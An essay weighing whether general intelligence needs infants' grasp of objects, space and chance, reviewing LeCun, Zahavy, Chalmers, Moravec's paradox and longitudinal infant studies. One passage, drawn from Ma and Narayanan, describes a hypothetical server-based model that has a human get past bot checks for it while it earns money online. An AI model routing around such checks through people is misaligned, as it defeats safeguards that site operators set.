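- *The child.* In the first four years, a child is awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and each carries about one byte a second. That is 2 megabytes a second, or about 115 terabytes by the age of four.
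- *The language model.* A typical large model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words into which it splits text. At three bytes each, they come to 90 terabytes. Someone who read for nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to get through them.

LeCun infers that a four-year-old understands the physical world better than a language model does because of the kind of data each learns from, not the amount, and that more text will therefore not help. Brodsky quotes his conclusion in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*: "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text."

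He has kept to this view as the models have improved. At the RAISE Summit in July 2026, he again put both totals at roughly 100 terabytes and called language models "completely useless" for signals such as video from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). In Seoul in October, he said that language is easy for machines and the real world is hard, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026). His example was that teenagers learn to drive in hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study that he and Randall Balestriero posted at the end of that month, which reported that a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size.

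The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are rough. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, relays an earlier version of the calculation in which each fibre carried ten bytes a second, the model trained on 10 trillion tokens, and the child received 50 times as much data as the model. LeCun has since cut the rate per fibre to a tenth, while the amount of text has tripled, so the child now receives only about 28% more. The argument still holds because it only requires the totals to be of similar size. But if the conclusion is the same whether the ratio is 50 or 1.3, the ratio can't lend it much support.

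A more serious problem is that bytes do not measure usable information. A camera that points at a blank wall all day may record gigabytes, but almost all the usable information is in the first frame. Text holds much more usable information per byte. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) points out that human thought has already compressed it, whereas visual data is raw. The sentence "Glass breaks when you drop it" takes up 29 bytes, while a child who watches a glass fall for one second receives 2 million by LeCun's figures.

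LeCun's reply, according to Le, is that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In this kind of learning, a system predicts hidden parts of its data from the rest. If nothing were redundant, no part would help predict any other, and the system would have nothing to learn. That is a good reason to think video can teach a system a lot. But it also means that 115 terabytes of video and 90 terabytes of text are not comparable amounts of teaching, and the calculation depends on their being comparable.

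The comparison reverses if we count words. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses an estimate that a child has been exposed to about 100 million words by age 13. LeCun's 30 trillion tokens are about 20 trillion words, or 200,000 times as many. Children evidently learn language from far fewer words than models do. This may be because children see and handle the things that words refer to, which would support LeCun's case. But people also talk to children and respond to what they say, and we can't determine from word counts which of these matters.

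Four years is too long a period for judging how much data the infant abilities require. If a three-month-old has had its eyes open for 500 hours, then at LeCun's rate it has received 3.6 terabytes of visual data, or 4% of the amount of text used to train the language model. Infants who already expect objects to persist at that age either learned this from that much smaller amount or did not have to learn it, and the total at age four does not help us decide which.

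Children who are blind from birth are a difficulty for this argument, because they receive none of the 115 terabytes. LeCun answers, as Brodsky also reports, that touch takes the place of vision for them. He may be right, but the calculation counts only the optic nerves, so he would need a separate estimate for touch.

LeCun also argues that an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of the system's own actions. The system can use this model to compare possible actions and choose a sequence that leads to its goal. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes babies of about eight months who throw one toy after another from a highchair and watch them fall, which he interprets as a test of whether gravity applies to everything. He says the method behind language models will not transfer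 to video, because a model can assign a probability to each of the finitely many possible next words but not to every possible next frame. In his view, the model has to predict an abstract summary of the scene that leaves out the details.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Brodsky that AI has used world models since the 1950s and that several subfields depend on them entirely. If so, LeCun is probably right that planning needs a world model. But a world model doesn't have to represent physical objects. A chess program predicts the consequences of its moves without representing the pieces as solid, and a system that plans a proof needs to predict what follows from a lemma, which doesn't involve physical objects.

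LeCun's argument for world models extends to the infant abilities only if he adds that human-level intelligence includes acting in the physical world. His favourite examples do add this, as when he asks why AI can pass the bar exam but can't clear the dinner table. A system that can't handle objects can't clear a table, so to that extent his argument is constitutive. The rest of it is a causal claim about all learners, that text alone cannot teach a system enough about the world. If that claim is true, a generally intelligent system must learn from something other than text at some stage, though it could read first and watch videos later.

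### Einstein's falling observer

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes a narrower claim, about scientific discovery. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models cannot invent fundamentally new explanations in physics, because people do so by simulating physical experience. The argument uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference.

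- *Deduction* goes from a rule and a case to a result. Rain wets the street, and it rained last night, so the street is wet. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be.
- *Induction* goes from many cases and results to a rule. The street has been wet after every rainy night so far, so rain wets the street.
- *Abduction* goes from a surprising result to something that would explain it. The street is wet, so perhaps it rained, or perhaps a water main burst. Sometimes the explanation is a new rule that nobody has thought of before.

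Zahavy then asks which of these produced general relativity. In 1907, Einstein realized that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a sealed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor accelerates up to them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of, just as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and made this a starting point of the new theory.

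Zahavy argues that induction could not have led Einstein to general relativity, because a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost none to reduce. Newton's theory fitted the observations extremely well. The one known exception was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Deduction could not have led him there either, since it works from axioms and Einstein needed new ones. Zahavy concludes that Einstein used abduction, comparing an imagined sensation of acceleration with a remembered sensation of weight, and that a language model has neither sensation.

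Zahavy grants that a modern model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, and that it might catch the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years after 1913. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy also accepts that models can do ordinary abduction, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. But they supposedly can't invent a cause for which no words exist yet. To remedy this, Zahavy proposes a simulated world in which the system can intervene, for instance by cutting the elevator's cable to see what happens.

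This is thin evidence that physical experience is necessary. One discovery made this way shows that the method works, not that it is the only one. Zahavy's other examples suggest that there are more. Kepler had a mystical belief in the central place of the Sun, and anger drove Marx to model capital. Neither the belief nor the anger came from simulating a physical sensation. Zahavy concludes more generally that inventors may need strong beliefs that don't follow from the data, and a machine might get such beliefs in many ways.

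The claim that the data contained no clue is also doubtful. An object's inertial mass measures how much it resists a push, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. By Einstein's time, experiments had shown that the two are equal to within about one part in a billion. Newton's theory allows for this but doesn't explain it, so it looks like a huge coincidence. Einstein called the resulting law, that everything falls at the same rate, "uncommonly peculiar". A system that looked for unexplained coincidences as well as errors could have started from this one without feeling anything.

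Zahavy could answer that finding a puzzle is not the same as solving it. The paper makes a similar point about the conflict between Newton's physics and the theory of electromagnetism, suggesting that a model might well notice the conflict but would struggle to resolve it. That is a fair reply, and the historical record can't settle the matter. Demis Hassabis has proposed a more direct test of whether a system that knows only the physics of 1911 can find general relativity.

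Even if Einstein needed physical intuition, it was not obviously the kind that infants have. Babies expect a box to fall when a hand lets go of it. Einstein had to accept that if someone falling from a roof let go of a box, it would stay beside them. Adults' mistakes about objects dropped from a moving carrier show that even their intuition is poor when a problem involves a moving observer. Einstein had years of physics training to correct his. The feeling of weight is a bodily sensation, not one of the three infant abilities.

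Einstein could hardly have imagined the box without some idea that objects persist and move along paths, but every other physicist of the time had that idea too, as did everyone who lived before them. Russell remarked to Brodsky that getting from images on the retina to the equations of electromagnetism took humanity tens of thousands of years of accumulated concepts. People had the infant abilities throughout. Those abilities may have been indispensable background, but we can't tell from the history of science, because no scientist has lacked them.

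Zahavy argues for a causal prerequisite of a single ability, the invention of new physical theories. Zahavy says the proposal is tailored to the physical sciences, and that in mathematics the "experience" behind a new idea may be abstract. The recent AI proofs of famous conjectures do not refute the argument, because someone had already stated what to prove. The argument also does not imply that a system must be able to do what Einstein did to have general intelligence. If the standard is a well-educated adult, that requirement is too strict, because almost no such adult could meet it.

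### Physical tasks as part of the definition

In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) define AGI as an autonomous machine that matches or exceeds human abilities to learn and reason "across diverse tasks and in a broad range of environments". They call a system embodied if it senses and acts in an environment, which may be virtual. They point out that there is no agreed test for AGI, so its arrival will depend on whether enough influential people are convinced. They doubt that most careful researchers would be convinced by anything less than a robot that copes with uncontrolled, real situations for a long time.

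They give two other reasons why a system that knows only language would fall short. The first is that a planner has to know which routes are feasible, which depends on things like headroom and how much weight a floor can bear. The second is that language gives someone's interpretation of reality and leaves much of it out. For example, whether you can eat a particular banana depends on whose it is, whether it is made of wax and whether the meal has started. Even a simple judgement that the banana is ripe ultimately rests on people having eaten bananas of that colour without coming to harm.

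The banana example proves less than intended. Hardly anyone has personally tested every food they consider safe. We rely on what others tell us, and a language model can do the same. Someone must have eaten the bananas, but it need not have been the system answering the question.

Tan and Jaiswal anticipate the objection that motor control and obstacle avoidance belong to robotics, while AGI is about high-level learning and reasoning. They reply that one could exclude vision and language on the same grounds, until only abstract reasoning was left. They add that early AI research tried to treat abstract reasoning separately and oversimplified the problem. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks it is obvious which abilities general intelligence includes. But it does not settle which ones to include, and we could still include vision and language and leave out motor control.

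In *AGI is Not Multimodal*, Spiegel (2025) similarly includes physical abilities in the definition of human-level AGI, which must be able to reason about sensing and movement, plan motions and coordinate with others. Spiegel argues that combining text with images, video or sound in multimodal models will not produce such AGI in the near term, and that researchers should start with interaction with an environment instead. The list of abilities is part of a definition, but the prediction about multimodal models is a causal claim. A multimodal model that soon acquired these abilities would refute the prediction while meeting that part of the definition.

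The embodiment argument mostly supports the claim that infant physical-reasoning abilities are part of what "general intelligence" means, so people who define the term more narrowly are not making a factual mistake.

The argument is also a stronger case for requiring knowledge of objects than for requiring a body. Someone giving advice on how to get a sofa up a narrow staircase needs to know that the sofa can't pass through the banister, but could give that advice without having arms.

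### Geometry and chance

Most of these arguments are about objects. Lake and colleagues list space and number among the core domains of early knowledge, but discuss only physics and psychology in detail. LeCun uses the example of falling toys, and Zahavy uses a falling physicist. Tan and Jaiswal's planner needs some geometry to fit under a low ceiling, and Luo and colleagues include space in core knowledge, but neither paper explains what a system could not learn without an infant's sense of a room's shape. None of these researchers argues that general intelligence depends on judging whether a handful of sweets is a likely sample from a jar.

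A causal argument for geometry would have to show that some later ability, such as proof or map reading, develops from that early sense of shape, and that a learner could not acquire it from definitions and worked examples. Zahavy's case study gives some reason for doubt. General relativity needed the geometry of curved space, in which familiar facts about parallel lines no longer hold. Einstein turned to the mathematician Marcel Grossmann for help with this geometry rather than finding it by intuition.

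Any system that learns from examples has to treat them as a guide to cases it has not seen, but this does not show that general intelligence requires infants' ability to reason about chance. A training procedure can rely on samples without the trained system being able to judge one. A spam filter, for example, learns from a sample of emails but cannot make judgements about samples of sweets. To show that the infant ability is necessary, someone would need to find a general skill that depends on such judgements, and then show that a system unable to make them could not acquire that skill.

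## The case that general intelligence does not require them

If the claim is that general intelligence would be impossible without the infant abilities, then a possible system that has general intelligence but lacks those abilities is enough to refute it, even if no such system exists. David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, uses this strategy against the related claim that nothing can think unless it has had senses.

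### Thinkers without senses

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer come to mean anything. The usual answer is grounding, a connection between a symbol and what it stands for, through perception, action or some other causal link. Critics of language models infer that a system that has received only text cannot really think, because it has no senses to connect its words to the world. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) calls the assumption behind this inference the sense-thought thesis, that nothing can think unless it can sense or once could.

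A past ability to sense is enough to satisfy the thesis, so someone who lost every sense yesterday is not a counterexample. Chalmers argues against the version that covers all possible thinkers, but leaves open whether a version limited to humans is true. He thinks it very likely that a person born with no working senses, not even a sense of their own body, would never develop the ability to think. He also defines sensing very broadly. Any one of outside input, sensory experience or picture-like representation counts, which makes the thesis easier to satisfy and harder to refute.

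Chalmers's counterexample is a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. The idea goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created in mid-air with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so they do not touch. Avicenna thought this man would still be sure he existed. But the man could see if someone uncovered his eyes, so Chalmers replaces him with an AI system that has no inputs. It starts by judging that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

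We can apparently imagine an AI system that thinks without senses, and do so without contradiction. Chalmers holds that whatever we can imagine without contradiction is possible unless there is a specific reason why not. For example, someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen, but this is impossible because hydrogen is part of what water is. Thinking might likewise have a hidden nature that involves the senses, in which case the AI system would only be doing something similar, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that a system that meets all the ordinary conditions for thinking is thinking, and that even if it is not, schminking would be about as good.

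He then considers several theories that might supply the hidden link. Each has a weak form about some thoughts and a strong form about all thoughts. He finds the weak forms mostly plausible but not the strong ones, and only the strong forms would rule out a pure thinker.

- *Concepts come from the senses.* This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Some researchers argue that even mathematical concepts have a sensory basis in humans, but most of the evidence is against them. One of them, Lawrence Barsalou, allows that AI systems might have concepts without such a basis.
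- *Thoughts depend on the thinker's surroundings.* Thinking about water may require some connection to water, but the thought that two plus two is four does not seem to require a connection to anything.
- *Tools outside the head are part of thinking.* Chalmers helped to develop this theory, and his argument for it assumed that some thinking uses no such tools.
- *Thinking depends on the body or on movement.* Arithmetic may require mental acts, but it is hard to see why it would require the ability to move.

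Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could have the concepts of number, cause and chance, and of an object in the abstract. It could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", or bodily actions like walking and dancing. At best it would understand red as Mary does in the thought experiment where she knows all the physical facts about colour but has never left a black-and-white room. Chalmers is less certain about space. He is inclined to think that part of our concept of space comes from perceiving it, and that a pure thinker would lack this part but could still learn the mathematics. He therefore concedes more about geometry than about the other two infant abilities.

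A pure thinker that also receives and produces language could do more. After reading enough about Barack Obama, it could think about him, because the name reached it through a chain of speakers that began with Obama. It would still only partly grasp sensory and bodily concepts, and arguably spatial ones too. Chalmers does not claim that language models are such thinkers, but he points out that the version of GPT-4 that could process images did little better than the text-only version on standardised tests, such as law exams. In the slides for a 2023 debate, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, he concludes that models do not need sensory grounding to perform well enough on cognitive tasks.

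The argument about pure thinkers does not show whether anyone could build one. Chalmers's imaginary system starts out able to do arithmetic, so he does not have to explain how it learned. LeCun could therefore agree with Chalmers that pure thinkers are possible and still maintain that no known method can teach a machine enough from text.

A system without senses could still have the infant abilities. Engineers could design a system that has never had a camera to expect solid things to persist, much as evolution built that expectation into babies if Spelke is right. So someone who thinks the infant abilities are necessary can agree that pure thinkers are possible, but add that they would all need that expectation.

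Chalmers's supporters could respond by also removing knowledge of physical objects from the thought experiment. It seems just as easy to imagine a being that proves theorems about primes but has no idea that one solid thing blocks another. But a being that can only do arithmetic is not generally intelligent. It would also have to understand other subjects, and many of those are hard to understand without knowing how objects behave. A doctor, for example, has to expect that a coin a child has swallowed is still somewhere inside the child. The thought experiment works for general intelligence only if our definition of "general" lets us leave such subjects out.

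### Learning in a different order

People learn about physical objects before they learn algebra because of how humans develop, and a system that starts from text might learn algebra without that earlier stage. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego took a similar view in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Johnson's summary for the university, they regard the human brain as only one possible design for an intelligent system. One of them, Leon Bergen, adds that language models learned about the world differently from how humans do.

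That means we cannot infer from babies that machines need these abilities, but it does not show that a machine could develop general intelligence without them, or that such a machine would match human intelligence.

Moravec's paradox gives some reason to expect that general intelligence could arise without infant physical-reasoning abilities. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. His explanation is that our ancestors' survival has depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain have become very good at it. We don't notice this skill because everyone has it. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and we are still bad at it. An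 essay in the archive of Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology, concludes that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting "in an absolute sense".

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, develops this explanation. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, far too few to specify the strength of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Evolution must therefore have worked mainly on how the brain learns rather than on the details of what it knows. (The genome could still encode core knowledge, since a few general principles might not take up much space.) AI systems already use at least as much computing power as a brain, and far more data. Erdil infers that the brain must have better learning algorithms for the tasks people still do better.

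Erdil expects those algorithms to be best for skills that are both old and important to how many descendants an animal left. Animals have communicated for a very long time, for example, but computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil's explanation is that an animal gains little from being good at communication when the rest of its species is bad at it.

On this basis, Erdil predicted in December 2024 that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics, along with software engineering, before plumbing, car repair or surgery. The prediction about mathematics has held up well. Erdil explains that this order seems backwards because we judge how hard a task is by how much people differ at it, and evolution has left little variation in the skills it optimized most. Some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others, but nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient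 as other people's. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) estimates which American jobs AI will affect, using the same kind of variation as one of four indicators of the paradox.

The theory gives mixed results for the infant abilities. Newly hatched chicks can see a partly hidden shape as whole, which suggests that this ability evolved long ago, so the theory predicts that machines will acquire this kind of object knowledge late. Baboons showed no sign of the human sensitivity to squares and right angles, which suggests that it evolved recently and should be comparatively easy to reproduce in machines. But the standard image-recognition networks in the same study made errors like the baboons', not like the humans'. That is the opposite of what the theory predicts, though one result with one type of network is weak evidence.

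*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from January 2026, objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard they are for people and for machines. AI researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, and those that are hard for both, like predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are hard for only one side, which makes human and machine difficulty seem like opposites. The essay also points out that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox, until it improved dramatically around 2012.

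*CogToM* (2026), a recent attempt at a broader comparison, fits this criticism better than the paper suggests. It tests whether language models understand what other people think and perceive, and compares the models' average accuracy on each task with how often two human experts agreed on the answer. The two figures were similar on most tasks. On a smaller group, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time but the models averaged only 30% to 80%, which the paper attributes to Moravec's paradox. Across all the tasks, though, those on which the experts disagreed more were usually also harder for the models.

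Part of Moravec's explanation supports the opposing view. It describes reasoning as "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because much older knowledge of how to perceive and act supports it. If that is true of all reasoning, a machine without this knowledge should reason badly. The fact-checking essay suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that can be learned without this knowledge. Its evidence is that early programs such as STRIPS could plan how to stack blocks in a world with fixed rules, but such programs failed on real problems that required common sense.

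The essay listed scientific research among the fields where AI reasoning had not yet replaced human expertise. AI systems have since proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, so a machine's reasoning in at least one demanding field can far exceed its physical skills. But the essay also proposes that AI reasons best where it gets quick and accurate feedback, as in chess, and worst where it doesn't, as in law. Mathematics is more like chess in this respect, since a computer can check a proof. The proofs are therefore strong evidence against the idea that all abstract reasoning needs a physical foundation, but weaker evidence about legal or medical judgement.

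### Problems on paper

In July 2026, Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, argued that current AI systems qualify as AGI if "general" means covering most problems that can be solved on paper. LeCun replied that, in that case, the "G" in AGI is misplaced.

Chen and colleagues had defended a similar conclusion in *Nature*. They hold that general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. It does not require perfection or mastery of everything, since no human has either. They describe three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. In their view, the best language models had reached the first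 two levels by February, and this is more than we ask of a person before calling them intelligent.

In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, a reader named Will Conner quotes reasons for dismissing the demand for a body as a bias against machines. On this view, we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only from radio messages, and the same goes for a brain in a vat. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

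Conner objects that Hawking did have a body, and that an alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. Another reader, Daniel Story, points out that the comment begins by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do. If some of those tasks involve movement, it is odd to call insisting on them a human-centred bias.

The examples of Hawking, the brain in the vat and the alien show that we don't require much movement to call something generally intelligent. They don't show that we would say the same of something that did not know how objects behave. Hawking knew what happens to a cup pushed off a table. The brain in the vat presumably knows it too, and so would any alien that could build a radio. Chen and colleagues' own standard for a world model is that a system can say what would happen if circumstances were different. A system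 that could not say where a ball would land if someone added a shelf would fall short of that standard in at least one area.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a different objection in the same discussion. A large enough table of stored answers could pass any test conducted through a keyboard, but the intelligence would belong to whoever filled in the table. Good answers therefore don't prove intelligence unless we also know something about how the system produces them. This is right in principle, but such a table is a poor description of current models, because a system that finds a proof no human had found can't have copied it from the people who built the system.

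LeCun replies on different grounds. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, he and three co-authors argue that even humans are not general. They say people are good at what their ancestors needed to survive, and seem general to themselves because they are unaware of the abilities they lack. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is in their view good at chess only by human standards, since it is easy to write a program that plays far better. Hassabis and Elon Musk had objected that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answer that with realistic amounts of these, a brain can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

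If they are right, claims about what general intelligence requires are about something no person has. They would replace the goal of AGI with systems that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and at other useful tasks as well. These include physical tasks, such as clearing tables and packing boxes. But a system only has to be able to learn them, so it could qualify before it had learned anything about solid objects, provided it would learn about them quickly when a task required it. LeCun's preferred goal therefore allows a system to acquire the infant abilities late, although he thinks a good model of the world would make all this learning faster.

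Wilson and LeCun disagree largely about definitions. They could agree on exactly which problems a current model can and cannot solve and still disagree about whether it is general. LeCun's paper anticipates the complaint that this is just semantics, and argues that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. That is a reason to choose a definition carefully, but it does not show that either definition is correct.

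Some of the disagreement is factual. LeCun's measure is speed of learning, and researchers can test whether the models that do well on paper also learn quickly. A written exam can also include physical problems, such as how to get a sofa up a narrow staircase or the library question about the two white books. Someone who accepts Wilson's "on paper" definition therefore can't assume that it excludes the infant abilities.

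A language model that meets this definition may also have learned some of the infant abilities in training. If so, we can't tell from its success whether it could have met the definition without them.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, look for a middle position. They agree with critics of language models that symbols must be connected to some reality outside themselves, but they argue that this reality can be digital, so an intelligent system does not need a body. They count a system as intelligent if it has four properties.

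- *Motivation* means that the system prefers some states of its environment to others and acts to reach them. The symbols alone don't make one state better than another, so motivation requires grounding.
- *Prediction* means anticipating the signals that will come next. Language models do this very well from statistical patterns, so Ma and Narayanan think it does not require grounding.
- *Understanding of causes* comes from acting and seeing what changes. This requires an environment with consistent rules, but the environment need not be physical.
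- *Learning from experience* requires a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, and so requires grounding for the same reason as motivation.

They illustrate this with a language model that lives on a server and has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and sells code fixes or small programs online. A cooperative human transfers money and gets past bot checks, but only on the model's instructions. The model tracks which activities earn the most and does more of them. It has all four properties without needing a body.

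Ma and Narayanan's argument that intelligence requires grounding treats sufficient properties as required ones. They go through five established definitions of intelligence and argue that a system with all four properties would satisfy each of them. They conclude that intelligence requires grounding because three of the properties do, but a system without those properties might also be intelligent. Similarly, a car with a full tank is sufficient for getting to town, and the car requires fuel, but one can get to town without fuel by walking. Ma and Narayanan add that prediction alone would not satisfy any of the definitions, which rules out only one way of being intelligent without grounding.

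Chen and colleagues provide a possible example. They compare language models to the oracle at Delphi, which answered questions but never set out to do anything, and they count such a system as intelligent. Ma and Narayanan could reply that an oracle that tries to answer correctly has a goal, even if someone else chose it. They say that a program that only follows instructions could be intelligent. But if answering correctly is enough to meet the requirement for motivation, almost any system would meet it.

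This mistake affects only half of their conclusion. To show that a body is unnecessary, they need only establish that the four properties are sufficient for intelligence and that a system without a body could have all four. So their case against embodiment is stronger than their case for grounding, although the title gives the two equal weight.

Ma and Narayanan discuss physical intuition only briefly. They argue that intelligence is mastery of one's environment, so a system in a digital environment does not need to know how physical things behave. By that standard, a chess program that mastered the board would be well on its way to intelligence. The first of their five definitions, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is more demanding because it requires the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". Ma and Narayanan could reply that there are many different digital environments,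 but their own example suggests that the physical world would be hard to exclude. A system that makes money online has human customers, and one of them will eventually want a program that calculates how many boxes fit in a van.

Grounding does not supply the missing knowledge of physical objects either. The model's symbols could be firmly connected to files, prices and bank balances without any of them standing for a solid object. A system could therefore satisfy Ma and Narayanan's requirement and still know less about hidden objects than a baby.

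They also argue that a system without a body could learn physical intuition from images and sound if it needed to, given enough data and computing power. But they concede that this would be extremely inefficient, that embodied systems will probably become intelligent first, and that bodily experience "may be the only tractable way" to acquire physical intuition. Someone building a robot or household assistant could read that as a recommendation to start with a body.

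## Whether early physical abilities build later intelligence in humans

If later intelligence grows out of what babies know about objects, shapes and samples, babies who know more should tend to become more able children. Psychologists check this by testing infants and retesting the same children years later. Such studies are rare and small, and the families who take part are not typical. In *The Efficiency of Infants' Exploratory Play Is Related to Longer-Term Cognitive Development*, researchers observed 130 infants playing, but only 38 came back at age three, and those 38 had an average IQ of 120.

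### Testing the same children twice

Perez and Feigenson, in *Stable individual differences in infants’ responses to violations of intuitive physics* (2021), studied 65 infants. At 11 months they watched a toy roll down a ramp towards a wall, and at 17 months they watched a different toy slide along a block. One group saw an impossible outcome both times, with the first toy passing through the wall and the second going over the edge of the block and staying in the air. The other group saw ordinary outcomes both times.

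Infants who looked longest at the first impossible outcome tended to look longest at the second. The correlation was 0.38, which means the two looking times shared about 14% of their variation (0.38 squared). For infants who saw ordinary outcomes, the correlation was −0.12. Perez and Feigenson conclude that babies differ in how strongly they react to impossible events, and not just in how long they look at anything.

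That conclusion needs a larger study. The two correlations come from about 38 and 26 infants, and in groups that small, a gap this large between the correlations would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

The link with later abilities is weaker still. When the children were about three, 50 parents filled in a questionnaire that asked, for example, how much effort their child put into working out confusing things. Looking time at 17 months correlated with this kind of curiosity at 0.38 among children who had seen the impossible events. The correlation was 0.37 among the other children, but it was not statistically significant, mainly because there were fewer of them. The study is therefore not good evidence that later curiosity is tied to surprise at impossible events in particular. Parent-rated curiosity is also not the same as intelligence.

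Babies who react strongly to impossible events may not know more physics than other babies. When children aged 14 to 27 months watched surprising events involving either objects or people, a single general tendency to look longer at surprises fitted their behaviour better than separate tendencies for objects and for people.

A better-known result concerns number, another of Spelke's core systems, though not one of the three infant abilities. Starr, Libertus and Brannon, in *Number sense in infancy predicts mathematical abilities in childhood* (2013), used data from six-month-olds who had watched two screens. One alternated between, say, 10 and 20 dots, while the other showed dots that changed in size and position but not in number. Infants who notice the change in number tend to prefer the first screen. Three years later, 48 of the children took a standard test of early mathematics. Their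 scores had a correlation of 0.28 with their preference in infancy, which accounted for about 8% of the variation in scores.

Controlling for the children's IQ did not weaken the link. But the reported p-value of 0.03 is consistent with a one-sided test, which tests for a positive correlation only. The more usual two-sided test gives about 0.054. Half of the children had also done a version of the infant task with changes of colour or size. Neither version predicted mathematics in that half, though 24 children are too few to show much. Starr and colleagues also note that studies of older children have had mixed results on whether a sharper sense of number goes with better mathematics.

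The evidence for geometry is somewhat better. In *Spatial Processing in Infancy Predicts Both Spatial and Mathematical Aptitude in Childhood*, Lauer and Lourenco (2016) showed 53 infants aged 6 to 13 months two streams of pictures of a Tetris-like shape in changing orientations. In one stream, every third picture was a mirror image, and 47 infants looked more at that stream. At age four, the children who had preferred it more strongly tended to be better at working out which shape two pieces would make (a correlation of 0.47) and at mathematics (0.42). Both links remained after Lauer and Lourenco controlled for vocabulary, working memory and four other general abilities.

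But the infants' scores did not significantly predict any of those general abilities. The results suggest that an early spatial skill contributes to mathematics, or shares a cause with it, but they don't show that it contributes to intelligence as a whole. The scores also did not predict how well the four-year-olds used the shape of a room to find their bearings, which is the geometric ability toddlers most clearly have. Lauer and Lourenco also gave the four-year-olds a physical-reasoning test, which would have been the most relevant here, but the answers were too inconsistent to analyse.

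*Core foundations of abstract geometry* (Dillon, Huang and Spelke, 2013) connects room geometry with map reading, but the study did not follow children from infancy. It tested 45 four-year-olds twice within two weeks. The children searched for a sticker in a rectangular enclosure after being spun around blindfolded, and picked the odd shape out of six. They also used a map of a triangle to find places in a real triangular layout, which was either three walls with the corners missing or three corners with gaps in the walls.

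Children's skill at finding the sticker predicted how well they used the map when the layout had only walls, and their skill at spotting the odd shape predicted how well they used it when the layout had only corners. Both effects were modest (standardised coefficients of about 0.33) and held after allowing for age and verbal intelligence. Dillon and colleagues infer that children interpret maps with two separate kinds of geometry, which they do not yet combine. But skill with shapes also predicted success with the walls, with a coefficient of 0.26 that was not significant but not much smaller than the others, so the separation is less clean than that inference suggests. Because the children did all the tasks at the same age, the results cannot show which ability came first or whether either helped to produce the other.

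### Babies who get bored quickly

One of the best infant predictors of IQ is how babies react to repeated and new pictures, which requires no physical reasoning. Babies look less and less at a picture they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation, and most regain interest when a new picture appears. *A meta-analysis of infant habituation and recognition memory performance* (McCall and Carriger, 1993) pooled studies that compared these reactions in the first year with IQ between the ages of one and eight. The average correlation was 0.36, and it was about the same for habituation as for recognising something new.

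Other estimates vary widely. Seitz, Attig and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Habituation-Dishabituation Tasks in NEPS Starting Cohort 1*, cite meta-analyses by McCall in 1994 and Kavšek in 2004 that found correlations of 0.45 for habituation and 0.39 for recovery of interest. But they also cite studies in which habituation at three months predicted IQ four years later at no more than 0.21, and one in which its indirect effect on school achievement ten years later was 0.06. They warn that small laboratory studies can exaggerate such effects. McCall and Carriger also report that, for infants without medical or other risk factors, the infant tests did not consistently predict IQ better than the parents' education and social position.

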